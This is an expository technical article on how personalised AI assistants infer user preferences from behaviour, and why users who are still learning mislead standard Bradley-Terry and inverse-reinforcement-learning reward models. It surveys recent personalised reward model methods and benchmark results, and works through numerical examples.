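# Inferring the preferences of people who are still learning: reward models for personalised AI assistants

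## What an assistant infers from behaviour, and why a learning user misleads it

A personalised AI assistant adapts to one person's preferences, such as how long answers should be and whether it should write a text for them or help them write it. Few users state these preferences, so the assistant infers them from behaviour: which of two responses the user picks, what they correct and what they accept unchanged. Most methods for doing this assume that users already know what they want and how to get it, and that they choose otherwise only by occasional mistake. But many users are still experimenting, and would not repeat some of the choices they make in the first weeks. An assistant that treats these early choices as settled preferences learns the wrong preferences and acts on them.

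### Reward functions and reward models

A reward function gives each option in each situation a number for how much the user values that option there. It is a modelling device that nobody can observe directly, and using it means assuming that everything the user cares about in a choice fits on a single scale. A reward model is a learned estimate of a reward function, usually a neural network trained on choices between responses. In a personalised reward model, the scores also depend on which user is asking.

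Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual construction. Engineers take a language model and add a small layer that turns its final internal state into one number, the score. People then compare two responses to the same request and mark the better one, and training pushes the score of the preferred response above the score of the other. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

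P(user prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Here r(A) is the reward of A. If both options have equal rewards, the probability that the user chooses A is one half. If A's reward is higher by 1, the probability is about 73%, and if it is higher by 3, about 95%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that the probability of a user choosing one response over another depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Adding 5 to every reward leaves every predicted choice unchanged. Comparisons can therefore show how much more a user values one response than another, but not how much they value either. This is a limit on identifiability, which is whether unlimited data of this kind could single out the true reward function.

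### Reading rewards off behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for the reward function behind observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described the task as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". If the demonstrator, the person who supplies the behaviour, always took the best option, each choice would give a simple inequality in which the chosen option is worth at least as much as every alternative.

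People make mistakes, so most work uses a less strict assumption, the Boltzmann model, in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × reward). β measures how reliably the person picks what is best for them. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come to choose the best option almost every time. With two options and β = 1, the Boltzmann model is exactly the Bradley-Terry formula, so training a reward model on pairs of responses involves the same assumption about human error as much of IRL.

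Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that this account covers many kinds of behaviour besides explicit comparisons. Someone demonstrating a task chooses one way of doing it out of all the ways they could have shown. Someone pushing a robot's arm aside chooses one push out of many, and someone switching a robot off chooses to stop it rather than let it carry on. Once the observer has written down the options and what each would have led to, they can use Bayes' rule to treat the choice as evidence about the reward function. Jeon and colleagues warn that the observer may get the options wrong when nobody displays them. This warning matters more with a newcomer, because a user has not turned down an option they never noticed.

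A system that infers preferences can be an observer, which only watches the user's choices, or an assistant, which also acts. The assistant's actions affect what the user gets to experience, and through that, what the user chooses next.

Under the Boltzmann model, users make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. For a given set of options, they are as likely to make a mistake in session one thousand as in session one, because the formula doesn't allow for improvement.

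### Choosing before you know what the options are worth

The standard model of someone who does get better is the bandit, in which a person chooses repeatedly among options, called arms, without knowing their average rewards at the start. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines that look alike but pay differently. In the basic version described in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019), the chooser picks one arm per round and sees only that arm's reward. The chooser therefore has to explore, or try arms that may turn out poor, because a person who always pulls arm 1 can't find out whether arm 2 is better. In Slivkins's examples the chooser is mostly an algorithm, such as one that tries out headlines for a news site. For a personalised assistant, the relevant chooser is the user, and the arms are the different kinds of help on offer.

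Regret is the reward lost by not having chosen the best arm from the start. If the best arm pays μ* on average, and the arm chosen in round t pays μ(a_t), then

regret after T rounds = T × μ* − [μ(a_1) + … + μ(a_T)].

A no-regret learner is one whose average regret per choice tends to zero. Total regret can still grow forever, as long as it grows more slowly than the number of choices. For example, a learner whose total regret is 10 units after 100 choices and 100 units after 10,000 has cut its average regret from 0.1 to 0.01. The definition doesn't specify the learning rule, which is the procedure the learner uses to turn past experience into the next choice.

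### Twenty sessions with one user

Suppose a user regularly asks an assistant for help with writing, and each time can choose either a full draft or an outline with comments. The draft is worth 0.2 to them and the outline 0.9, and their β is 2. They know what the draft is like but hardly know what the outline is like. In the first ten sessions they choose the draft eight times, and in the next ten, having seen how the comments help them, they choose the outline eight times.

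Now let an observer who knows β, and who takes the user for a demonstrator, estimate how much more the user values the draft. Under the Boltzmann model the ratio of the two choice probabilities is exp(β × difference in reward). Putting the observed counts in place of the probabilities and solving for the difference gives

estimated difference = (1/β) × ln(n_draft / n_outline),

where n_draft and n_outline count how often the user took each. The same formula comes out of the averaging method that Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, analyse, when there are only two options.

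| Sessions used | Drafts | Outlines | Estimated value of draft minus outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 8 | 2 | +0.69 |
| 1 to 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 11 to 20 | 2 | 8 | −0.69 |
| True difference | | | −0.70 |

The preference estimated from the first ten sessions has almost exactly the right size but the wrong sign, so an assistant that relied on it would make drafts the default. All twenty sessions together suggest that the user has no preference, which fits neither the early sessions nor the late ones. Only the last ten sessions give the correct estimate. This is by design, because a user with these values and β = 2 who knows both options chooses the outline with probability 0.80.

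The +0.69 still measures how much better the user *thought* the draft was at the time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use two models of a learner. In one of them, the person chooses by the Boltzmann formula, but using their current guess at each reward instead of the true reward, and the guesses improve with experience. Under this model, the observer has correctly inferred the user's early beliefs but mistaken them for the user's values.

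Changing β would not fix this, because no positive value changes the sign of an estimate. Setting β to 1 doubles every estimate in the table, and setting it to 4 halves them. More data helps, but slowly. If the user keeps taking the outline four times in five, the estimate from all sessions reaches −0.52 after a hundred sessions and −0.67 after a thousand. This assumes that the assistant keeps offering outlines, which it may have little reason to do after the first ten sessions.

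Each draft adds 0.7 to this user's regret, so their average regret per session falls from 0.56 in the first ten sessions to 0.14 in the next ten. The user is clearly improving but is still not a no-regret learner, because if someone keeps making the mistake one time in five, their average regret stays at about 0.14 per session. Assuming that a user settles into Boltzmann behaviour is different from assuming that they are a no-regret learner. The two assumptions differ about what learning leads to, and an observer can infer different things under each.

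The first row of the table describes the learner-demonstrator mismatch, the error of reading a learner's choices as those of a demonstrator who already knows what is best. It is a form of misspecification, which means using a model of the user that does not describe how the user chooses. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, measured how much harm this error can do. They simulated demonstrators moving around a five-by-five grid with a hole and two rewarding squares. Each rewarding square had one of five values from 0 to 4, giving 25 possible reward functions. The demonstrators began without knowing what their moves were worth and learned by trial and error. After 181 runs, an observer that modelled them as Boltzmann demonstrators with fixed habits assigned the true reward function a probability barely above the initial 4%.

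The earliest runs misled the observer most. Giles and Chan take this to justify experimenters' common habit of letting people practise before recording them. Results from simulated learners on a small grid are weak evidence of how large the error would be for a real assistant. A practice period would also be hard to apply to an assistant, because a user's first sessions are usually real work, and the assistant has to help with that work before it has any other evidence of what the user prefers.

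### Three reasons why a user's choices change

So far we have assumed that the outline was better for the user all along and that they found this out. The same twenty choices also fit other explanations, and the meaning of the eight early drafts depends on which explanation is right.

**The user is learning what they like.** Giles and Chan use music as an example, since a person may not know how much they enjoy a genre until they have tried it. The user's reward function stays fixed while their estimate of it changes. In this case, taking the draft in session three was a mistake by the user's own standards, though quite possibly a sensible choice given what they knew.

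**The user is learning how to get what they want.** Here the user knows what they value, but not which action brings it about. *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (2023) gives the example of a person learning to steer an unfamiliar robot. The person acts on an internal model of how the robot responds, and the model changes with practice. At first, they can know exactly where the robot's arm should go and still send it the wrong way. In the writing example, the user may have wanted sharp comments from the first day but asked for them so vaguely that they got generic ones, so they fell back on the draft. That too was a mistake, but it was about what a request leads to, not what the result is worth. Giles and Chan describe this as learning the dynamics of the environment. The plain bandit model leaves it out, and so does *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019),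 in which a robot helps a person who is still learning how much reward each arm gives.

There is some evidence that users of assistants learn in this way. Anthropic (2026) reported in the March edition of its Economic Index that long-standing users of its assistant Claude are more likely to get successful responses, and attributed this to habits and strategies they have developed. According to PPC Land, a trade news site, the report drew on a million conversations from one week in February and counted anyone with six months or more on Claude as experienced. The Decoder puts the gap at about 5 percentage points in the raw data, 3 after controls for the task, and roughly 4 with the full set of controls. However, these comparisons are between different people. Users who got poor results may have left before their sixth month, in which case part of the gap is due to selection rather than learning.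 *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), a conceptual account of how people respond to chatbots, describes the kind of learning that Anthropic infers. Users find out which phrasings work, learn the chatbot's limits and how to get around them, and have changed between interaction 10 and interaction 500.

**The user's preference has drifted.** Preference drift is a real change in what the user values, as opposed to a better grasp of an unchanged preference. Perhaps they wanted finished text during a busy month and now want to become a better writer. If so, the draft was worth more to them in session three, and they were right to take it then. Similarly, Slivkins lists versions of the bandit problem in which the reward of each arm may shift a little from one round to the next, or wander at random. Because the best arm can change, even a chooser who always knows which arm is best will switch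 arms.

Which explanation is true hardly matters for predicting what the user will pick in session 21, because all of them favour the recent choices over the old ones. It matters more for judging what the assistant should have done earlier. If the user was learning what they like, nudging them towards the outline in session one would have spared them several poor sessions. If they were learning how to ask, showing them a better request would have done the same. If their preference drifted, the nudge would have pushed them away from the option that was right for them at the time. The explanation also affects later predictions, since a corrected mistake is no reason to expect the user to go back to drafts, whereas a past preference may return with the next busy month.

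A user's behaviour can vary without any change in the user. *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026), a study of software that draws out what a person wants while it builds an interface for them, followed three people through six or seven sessions each over three to four days. Several of their preferences about how the software should consult them had settled by the second session and stayed the same afterwards. Others kept varying with the context. For example, whether a participant wanted to respond to a rough sketch depended on what the sketch stood for. A reward function takes the situation as an input, so it can represent this variation without any learning or drift. An observer who leaves the situation out will mistake it for learning or drift. Three people over a few days cannot show how common this is. Stable preferences also showed up more clearly in how the participants felt about being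 consulted than in whether they acted on it, which is a difficulty for anyone who infers values from behaviour.

### An old question

Learners were part of IRL from the beginning. When Stuart Russell introduced the problem to AI researchers in 1998, he asked whether one could determine an agent's reward function "by observation during, rather than after, learning". By 2022, most of the field treated the demonstrator as someone who had finished learning, but that year Guo, Agrawal and colleagues quoted Russell's passage and returned to his question in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*.

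Guo and colleagues argue that this threw information away. Someone who always pulls the best arm shows that the other arms are worse, but not by how much. If the user in the writing example had known everything from the start and never slipped, they would have taken the outline all twenty times, and the observer could not have told whether they valued the draft at 0.89 or at 0. A person who is still exploring tends to give up a very poor arm sooner than one that is nearly as good as the best, so when they drop an arm is evidence of its worth. An observer who expects a learner can therefore use the early choices that would mislead one who expects a demonstrator, at least if the observer has a fair idea of how that learner explores.

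Abdel Sadek and colleagues restate the problem for current systems, using the example of a film recommender whose user tries a range of genres before deciding that they enjoy thrillers most. The recommender has to infer the user's true taste from choices the user made to discover it. They write that the problem becomes more pressing with "increasingly personalized AI assistants", which will have to infer preferences across many tasks that their users have not yet mastered. In their formal version, the learner sees the reward of each choice, while the observer sees only the choices and must estimate the reward function at every step. They prove that how well any observer can do depends on what one assumes about the learner and on what counts as a correct answer. For the user with the drafts and outlines, the observer need only name the outline as the better option under a modest standard,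 but must work out the −0.7 under a stricter one.

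## Fixed preferences plus noise: personalised reward models

Suppose the user with the drafts and outlines had known from the first day what both were worth. With a β of 2, they would still choose the draft one time in five, but these mistakes would rarely mislead an observer. Over ten sessions, they would pick the outline more often than the draft with probability 0.97, and the draft more often with probability below 0.01. Even over three sessions, the option they chose more often would be the right one nine times in ten. If all users are like this, more data removes the effect of their mistakes, and the observer doesn't need a theory of how people learn.

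This is a good case for the standard approach, and two further points support it. People bring many of their preferences about text with them, such as a dislike of long introductions, and need no practice with an assistant to acquire them. And in the usual comparison the user reads both responses before choosing, so they know more about the options than someone who must decide in advance what kind of help to ask for. (They may still not know what a response will do for them. The worth of an outline may only show once the text is finished.)

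On this view, the hard part is that each user supplies so little data. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 5.7 conversations per user in PRISM, a dataset of conversations in which crowdworkers scored the responses of several language models. The calculation above was also easier because it offered the same two options every time. In practice, each comparison involves a new request and two new texts, and the reward model has to score texts the user has never seen. Ten comparisons are too few to train a neural network to do that, so every design below learns most of what it needs from other users and the rest from the individual's own comparisons.

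### Why one shared model fails people who disagree

The simplest way to learn from other users is to pool everybody's choices and train one reward model. According to Lee and colleagues, if one user prefers a formal response to a request and another prefers a casual one, the shared model scores both responses about the same and satisfies neither user.

A shared reward is also wrong when the split is uneven. Suppose 70% of users prefer the formal response, 30% prefer the casual one, and each user picks the one they prefer 80% of the time. The formal response then wins 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of the comparisons, which gives a reward difference of ln(0.62/0.38) = 0.49 under the Bradley-Terry model. Each user's own difference is either +1.39 or −1.39, so the shared estimate is too small for the majority and has the wrong sign for the minority.

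In the draft and outline example, the same arithmetic gave zero over all twenty sessions because one user's early choices cancelled their late ones. A personalised reward model does not average across users, but most of the models below still average over each user's whole history.

Most of them also keep the Bradley-Terry training objective and change only how the reward depends on the user:

loss = −Σ ln σ( r_u(x, y⁺) − r_u(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

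Here x is the request, y⁺ is the response that user u chose, y⁻ is the one they rejected, and the sum runs over all users and all their comparisons.

### A hidden vector for each user

Variational preference learning, which Poddar and colleagues proposed in 2024, is the starting point for much of the later work. An encoder network reads a few of the user's comparisons and outputs a probability distribution over a hidden vector z, a list of numbers that stands for whatever distinguishes this user. A single reward network, shared by everyone, then takes z as an extra input and computes r(x, y, z). Training minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, averaged over likely values of z, plus a penalty:

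average loss over z + λ × KL( q(z | user's comparisons) ‖ p(z) ).

The KL term measures how far the encoder's distribution q for this user is from a fixed starting distribution p, and it makes the encoder less likely to memorise individual users. The method needs no demographic information. According to the summary in *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the method can also choose which comparisons to ask for, so that it can estimate z quickly.

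The method has done poorly in later tests by other groups. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an accuracy of 64.3% on PRISM, against 64.4% for a shared Bradley-Terry model, where accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons in which the model scores the user's chosen response higher. Lee and colleagues found that the method did worse than the shared model on all three of their datasets. They attribute this to posterior collapse, in which the encoder outputs nearly the same distribution for every user, and say it happens because the method infers each user's preferences in isolation when feedback is sparse. The penalty helps explain the collapse, since it is smallest when z carries no information about the user. All these results come from groups promoting a rival method, so they are weak evidence about how well the original works in the settings it was built for.

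### Weights on shared reward functions

Reward factorisation replaces the free-form vector with something more restricted. The system learns a small number K of basis reward functions that all users share, and each user gets only a set of weights on them:

r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y) = w_u1 × φ_1(x, y) + … + w_uK × φ_K(x, y).

Suppose φ_1 scores how finished a text is and φ_2 scores how much it helps the user write better. Let the draft score (1, 0) and the outline (0.5, 1). A user with weights (0.2, 0.8) then values the draft at 0.2 and the outline at 0.9, as in the running example. If the weights must be positive and add up to 1, the observer only has to learn one number about this user.

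The saving has a cost when the early choices mislead. Fitted to the first ten sessions, with eight drafts and two outlines, the best permitted weights are (1, 0), so the model describes someone who cares only about finished text. The same weights then apply to every other request the user makes, whatever it is about. (Whether values inferred in one task hold in another is a question for a later section.)

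LoRe and PReF, two factorisation methods from 2025, make a single best guess of each user's weights, which can be inaccurate when there is little data. Lee and colleagues tested PReF on PersonalLLM, a benchmark with simulated users. It scored 94.4% for users in its training data but 81.1% for new users with nine comparisons each, worse than the 90.5% that the shared model scored for those new users without personalisation.

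Lee and colleagues therefore keep track of how uncertain the weights are. In their method, Variational Reward Factorization, an encoder turns each of the user's comparisons into a bell curve with a mean μ_i and a spread σ_i. It then multiplies the curves together, which gives

σ_u² = 1 / Σ (1/σ_i²), and μ_u = σ_u² × Σ (μ_i / σ_i²),

so comparisons with a small spread count for more. Each basis function has a bell curve of its own in the same space, and the user's weight on it grows as the two curves come closer. The method also changes the training loss. If μ is the weighted average difference in reward between two responses, and s² is how much the basis functions disagree about that difference, then the predicted probability of the choice is

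σ( μ / √(1 + π s²/8) ).

With μ = 1.39, this gives the usual 80% when there is no disagreement and 70% when s² = 4. A comparison therefore has less influence on training when the user's weighted criteria conflict.

For new users, the method scored 61.6% on PRISM with about ten comparisons per user, compared with 60.2% for the shared model. On TL;DR, where human annotators choose between summaries of Reddit posts, it scored 62.4% with fifty comparisons per user, compared with 60.4%. Its probabilities were also better calibrated than the shared model's in most settings. On PRISM, the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies fell from 8.4 to 2.7 percentage points.

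This kind of uncertainty does not protect against a learner's early mistakes. In the formula for σ_u, each further comparison reduces the spread, whether or not it agrees with the others. Lee and colleagues do report greater uncertainty for a user whose preferences spread over five styles than for one who kept to two, with ten comparisons each. But a newcomer who keeps choosing drafts is consistent, so their model assigns them low uncertainty. The calibration test would not reveal the problem either, because it checks predictions of what people choose, not of what they would value once they knew more.

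### Learning where to start

Cai and colleagues use the same weighted sum in their method, Meta Reward Modeling, but concentrate on the weights from which a new user starts. Training runs in two loops. In the inner loop, the system takes the common starting weights w_0 and adjusts them with a small part of one user's comparisons:

w_u = w_0 − α × (gradient of the loss on that part).

In the outer loop, it tests the adjusted weights on the rest of that user's comparisons and changes w_0 and the basis functions so that the adjustment would have worked better. After training on many users, one small step from w_0 usually gives useful weights, and a new user's weights are set by taking one such step. Using more than two basis functions brought no noticeable gain.

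On PRISM, the method adapted to each new user from half of their roughly six conversations and reached 64.9%, compared with 64.2% for the shared model. On TL;DR, with fifty comparisons per new user, it reached 69.5%, compared with 68.2%. Cai and colleagues also report somewhat higher figures, but for those the method used newer text embeddings (numerical representations of the responses) than the shared model did, so the figures above are the fairer comparison.

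A second component gives more weight during training to users whom the model still predicts badly after the inner loop. Cai and colleagues describe them as users with "unique or inconsistent feedback". The gain was small. Among new users on PRISM, accuracy for the worst-predicted tenth rose from 37.2% to 37.9%, still below chance. Part of this low figure is a selection effect, since with few test comparisons per person, some users score badly by chance. But the group could also include people who changed their minds halfway through, and their loss is high for a quite different reason from that of people with unusual tastes. Emphasising these users in training cannot help a model that has only one set of weights for both halves of their history.

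### Past comparisons in the prompt, and why they are not enough

A language model can also take the user's past comparisons as part of its input and use them to score a new response. This needs no encoder and no per-user weights. Zhang and colleagues tested this on PRISM using Llama 3.1 8B without further training, and including the history raised its accuracy from 52.0% to 56.2%. A shared Bradley-Terry model trained on the same population reached 63.3%.

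Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, tested whether models trained to use such histories take account of which response the user preferred. They swapped the labels "chosen" and "rejected" in some of the past comparisons, and kept only the cases where the swap reversed what the user should prefer in the new comparison. The models changed their prediction in only 14% of these cases. They did use the history, which raised training accuracy on one dataset from 48% to 97%, but test accuracy on that dataset was 53%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models rely on shortcuts, such as recognising which questions a user has asked before. Telling the models to pay attention to the labels did not reliably help.

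Their own method, Preference-Aligned Test-Time Training, published in September 2026, writes the comparisons into the model's parameters. For each comparison the system takes the internal activations at the end of the chosen and the rejected response, k⁺ and k⁻, and updates one weight matrix in selected layers:

W ← W + η × v (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ.

The vector v comes from the part of the model that computes the score. For a single layer, the update changes the score of a new response with activation k by

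c × Σ_i (k_i⁺ − k_i⁻) · k,

where c is a constant and the sum runs over the user's past comparisons. New responses gain if they resemble the ones the user chose and lose if they resemble the ones the user rejected. The system computes all this in a single pass, without the usual training procedure. Before that, developers train the whole model with the Bradley-Terry loss so that it makes good use of such updates. When Wang and colleagues repeated the label swap, the predictions changed in 78% of cases.

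One dataset has two types of simulated user, one that always prefers the more helpful response and one that always prefers the more honest response. With four comparisons per user, accuracy on this dataset rose from the shared model's 49.9% to 75.4%.

Wang and colleagues prove that, for a single layer, reversing every label reverses the whole adjustment. They offer this as evidence that the method captures the direction of a preference, and it is. It also means that a learner's later labels can cancel the earlier ones. If the sessions of the draft and outline user were alike enough to produce the same activations, the first ten would move the scores six steps towards the draft and the last ten would move them six steps back. After twenty sessions, the user would have the same reward model as someone who had never used the assistant.

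### A written profile

Zhang and colleagues change the form of the reward model. Their P-GenRM is a language model that, for each request, writes a description of the user, derives weighted scoring criteria, and marks each response against them. When a user asked for music, it put the most weight on specific and usable suggestions. When the same user asked about moral responsibility, it added a criterion for philosophical engagement. These differences reflect the situation rather than learning or drift.

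Training has three stages. The model first imitates example evaluations written by a stronger model. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for scoring the chosen response above the rejected one. It also gets a reward, with half the weight, for covering the user's explicit criteria in its evaluation, as judged by another language model. The last stage gradually includes more of the difficult comparisons.

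With three past comparisons per user and an 8-billion-parameter model, P-GenRM reached 72.7% accuracy on a selection from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous models. The shared Bradley-Terry model reached 67.2%. On PRISM, P-GenRM reached 65.3% and the shared model 63.3%. P-GenRM's accuracy rose to 75.9% on Chatbot Arena and 68.1% on PRISM when it wrote sixteen evaluations instead of one and averaged them with eight more based on the histories of similar users. With only the histories of similar users, and not the user's own, accuracy on Chatbot Arena fell to 66.9%.

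P-GenRM's score on Chatbot Arena rose from 59.8% with one comparison per user to 64.6% with two and 72.7% with three. It was 72.5% with four. Zhang and colleagues argue that judging whether a user is consistent takes at least three comparisons. But a learner's three consistent choices may all reflect the same mistake. If the system draws three of the first ten sessions at random, at least two will involve drafts 93% of the time, and a sensible reader of that history would write in the profile that the user likes finished text. The one advantage is that the profile is in plain language, so a user who saw it could object.

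### How large the gains are

The table gives accuracies in per cent. For the first three designs, it covers only new users.

| Design | Tested by | Data from each user | Benchmark | Shared model | Personalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden vector | Lee and colleagues | about 10 comparisons | PRISM | 60.2 | 58.8 |
| Weights with uncertainty | Lee and colleagues | about 10 comparisons | PRISM | 60.2 | 61.6 |
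| | | 50 comparisons | TL;DR | 60.4 | 62.4 |
| | | 9 comparisons | PersonalLLM (simulated) | 90.5 | 95.1 |
| Learned starting point | Cai and colleagues | about 3 conversations | PRISM | 64.2 | 64.9 |
| | | 50 comparisons | TL;DR | 68.2 | 69.5 |
| Comparisons in the prompt | Wang and colleagues | 4 comparisons | Two user types (simulated) | 49.9 | 53.3 |
| Test-time training | Wang and colleagues | 4 comparisons | Two user types (simulated) | 49.9 | 75.4 |
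| | | 4 comparisons | Four user types (simulated) | 58.4 | 64.0 |
| | | 4 comparisons | PersonalLLM (simulated) | 48.8 | 61.3 |
| Written profile | Zhang and colleagues | 3 comparisons | Chatbot Arena | 67.2 | 72.7 |
| | | 3 comparisons | PRISM | 63.3 | 65.3 |

The rows are hard to compare because the papers prepare the data differently and build on different language models. On PersonalLLM, a shared model scores 90.5% in one paper and 48.8% in another. Lee and colleagues always paired a user's highest-scoring response with their lowest-scoring one, which probably makes many comparisons easy to predict.

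The largest gains come from simulated users, which the researchers built from fixed formulas, so they have exactly the stable reward functions that the approach assumes. With real people, the gains over a shared model range from 0.7 to 5.5 points, and the hidden vector performs comparatively worse. The 5.5-point gain comes from 131 Chatbot Arena users, with a standard error of about 2 points on each figure.

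These results are consistent with stable preferences plus noise. If people choose their favourite only four times in five, even a perfect model predicts no more than 80% of their choices. But we would also expect accuracies in the sixties if some users were still finding out what they like, and these tests cannot distinguish the two explanations. Cai and colleagues caution that accuracy on held-out comparisons may not reflect how useful the resulting responses are. Zhang and colleagues trained an assistant on P-GenRM's scores, and the rating of its responses rose from 2.95 to 3.35 on a five-point scale, but the ratings came from three language models, not from the users.

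### Two repairs for imperfect users

Defenders of fixed preferences can accept that some choices are less reliable than others, and let the model account for it.

**Estimating β.** The observer can fit a separate β for each person or each type of feedback. Suppose that, on the same kind of question, a user's corrections agree with their real preference 95% of the time and their quick picks only 70% of the time. The log-odds are then 2.94 and 0.85, so β should be about 3.5 times as large for corrections. A model with a single β would give too much weight to quick picks and too little to corrections. Choices reveal only the product of β and the reward difference, so to separate the two, the observer needs a task where the right answer is known, or several types of feedback that express the same reward function.

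This works if the mistakes are random. It does not correct for the early drafts, because no positive β changes the sign of the estimate. More types of feedback do not help either if they all reflect the same ignorance. If the user picks drafts, asks for drafts and turns down outlines, each type of feedback alone gives a positive estimate for the draft. With positive β values, the joint estimate lies between the smallest and largest of these, so it is positive too. Only a negative β, about −2 in this case, would recover the true difference of −0.70, and it would describe a person who reliably picks what they like less.

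A separate β for each period fails for another reason. Eight drafts out of ten are as consistent as eight outlines out of ten, so the user's early and late choices look equally reliable. Feedback that the user gives after trying something could supply the missing information. If they rated the two early outlines highly, an observer who knew to trust ratings over picks could use those ratings.

**Estimating expertise.** The observer assumes that demonstrators differ in skill. In a simple version, demonstrator i picks the best option with probability ρ_i and otherwise chooses at random. With two options, they pick the better one with probability (1 + ρ_i)/2. The observer jointly estimates each ρ_i and which option is best, so it gives less weight to people who often choose at random.

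Applied to our user alone, this gives an expertise of 0.6 and ranks the draft above the outline. The outline is in fact better, but under that ranking the best fit to the first ten sessions is an expertise of zero, which still makes the observed choices about seven times less probable than the estimate above does. No value of ρ_i describes someone who is wrong more often than chance.

Estimating a user's expertise by comparing them with others requires that people share a goal, and personalised reward models are built because people often don't. Suppose nine experienced users mostly take outlines and one newcomer mostly takes drafts. The resulting estimate is that the outline is better and the newcomer has little skill. This is right for a newcomer who is still learning, but one who really does want drafts would produce the same data and therefore the same estimate.

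A reward model can account for some systematic errors if they correlate with something observable. *From Correctness to Preference* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate what a shopper or traveller is interested in from what they choose because others do. Its reward model has an "interest" branch, trained with more weight on choices of unpopular items, and a "conformity" branch, trained with more weight on choices of popular ones. The paper states that this structure alone does not guarantee a true separation. For a user who is still learning, the clue corresponding to item popularity would be how often they had tried each option before choosing, but none of the reward models in the table takes this as an input.

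### Data without dates

Cai and colleagues name the assumption of static preferences as a limitation of their method. They write that real preferences may evolve and that existing benchmarks mostly offer static snapshots. Lee and colleagues and Wang and colleagues leave evolving preferences to future work. All three describe preference drift, where the user's reward function changes. A user who is still learning has a static reward function, so the stated limitation does not cover them, but the methods still get their preferences wrong.

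None of the four papers behind the table reports an experiment that uses the order of a user's choices as evidence. Cai and colleagues divide each user's data into two halves and do not describe a division by date. Lee and colleagues sample the comparisons for their encoder, and multiplying bell curves gives the same result in any order. In the method of Wang and colleagues the updates simply add up, and their simulated users have no history in the first place, since the researchers label a common pool of comparisons according to each user's formula. Zhang and colleagues come closest. P-GenRM sees only turns that precede the current one, but it draws its three at random from among them. After the user's twenty sessions, such a draw is as likely to contain mostly drafts as mostly outlines, while a draw from the last ten would contain mostly outlines 93% of the time. (HorizonBench and methods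 that update a user's vector online belong with the work on changing preferences.)

How researchers split the data also determines whether a benchmark can reveal the learner-demonstrator mismatch. Suppose they train on a random half of the user's first ten sessions and test on the other half. A model that always predicts the draft would be right about 80% of the time, and a model that knows the user's true values and predicts the outline would be right about 20%, so the benchmark would rank the wrong model first. If they trained on the first ten sessions and tested on the next ten, the two scores would swap.

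## Modelling how the user learns

If an observer knows how a user learns, the order of the user's choices becomes evidence. Suppose the user with the drafts and outlines, whose β is 2, knows that a draft is worth 0.2 to them but starts out guessing that an outline is worth −0.5. The observer wants to know whether an outline is worth 0.9 to them or whether the guess is right. Suppose also that the user learns the true value after session ten. In the first ten sessions they act on the guess and take the draft about four times in five whatever the true value is, so those ten choices, eight of them drafts, favour neither answer. After that, they take the outline about four times in five if it is worth 0.9, and about one time in five if it is worth −0.5. The last ten choices, eight of them outlines, favour 0.9 by about 4,400 to 1. If the observer treats the user as a demonstrator instead, the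 twenty choices still cancel out.

The gain depends on having the right learning rule. Suppose the user tried their first outline in session two, and the observer assumes that one try is enough to correct the user's guess. Seven of the next eight choices were drafts. Under this assumption, they count against 0.9 as strongly as the late outlines count for it, so the evidence is evenly balanced again, as if the observer had ignored learning.

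The researchers in this section accept that dependence because they think watching someone learn to behave well reveals more about their preferences than watching them once they have learned. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli, 2020) gives the example of a driver learning a new circuit. The learner gets into dangerous situations, and how they respond shows which ones they want to avoid. An expert rarely enters such situations, so someone who watches only experts gets little of this evidence.

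### Simulating the learner under each possible reward function

Giles and Chan give the most direct method. The observer lists the candidate reward functions and keeps one simulated learner for each. For every demonstration the observer then does three things:

1. Compute how likely each simulated learner was to behave as the person did.
2. Use Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the candidates whose learners made that behaviour likely.
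3. Work out what the person's experience was worth under each candidate, and let each simulated learner update on it.

For the last step, the observer needs to see what happened to the person, but not how much they liked it. A writing assistant can see this because it knows which text the user received.

In the simplest example, a person chooses twice between two actions, and an observer wants to know which fruit they prefer. Action A gives an apple with probability 1 − ε and a banana with probability ε, and action B does the reverse. If ε is one half, the choice of action doesn't affect the outcome. A person who knows this has no reason to favour either action, so the observer learns nothing about their preference from their choices. Suppose instead that the person is still learning this, chooses A and happens to get an apple. If they prefer apples, they become more likely to choose A again,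 and if they prefer bananas, they become more likely to switch to B.

Suppose the preferred fruit is worth 1 and the other −1, β is 2, and the learner takes the first result at face value. An apple lover then repeats A with probability 0.88, and a banana lover with probability 0.12. These probabilities are the same for every ε because the learner reacts to the fruit they got. A demonstrator's choices do depend on ε: they pick the action that matches their taste 98% of the time when ε is zero and 69% of the time when it is 0.4. The demonstrator therefore reveals more than the learner in a predictable environment, but less in a noisy one. The learner's first choice is a guess and carries no information. Their second choice is informative, but it rests on a wrong conclusion about what A does.

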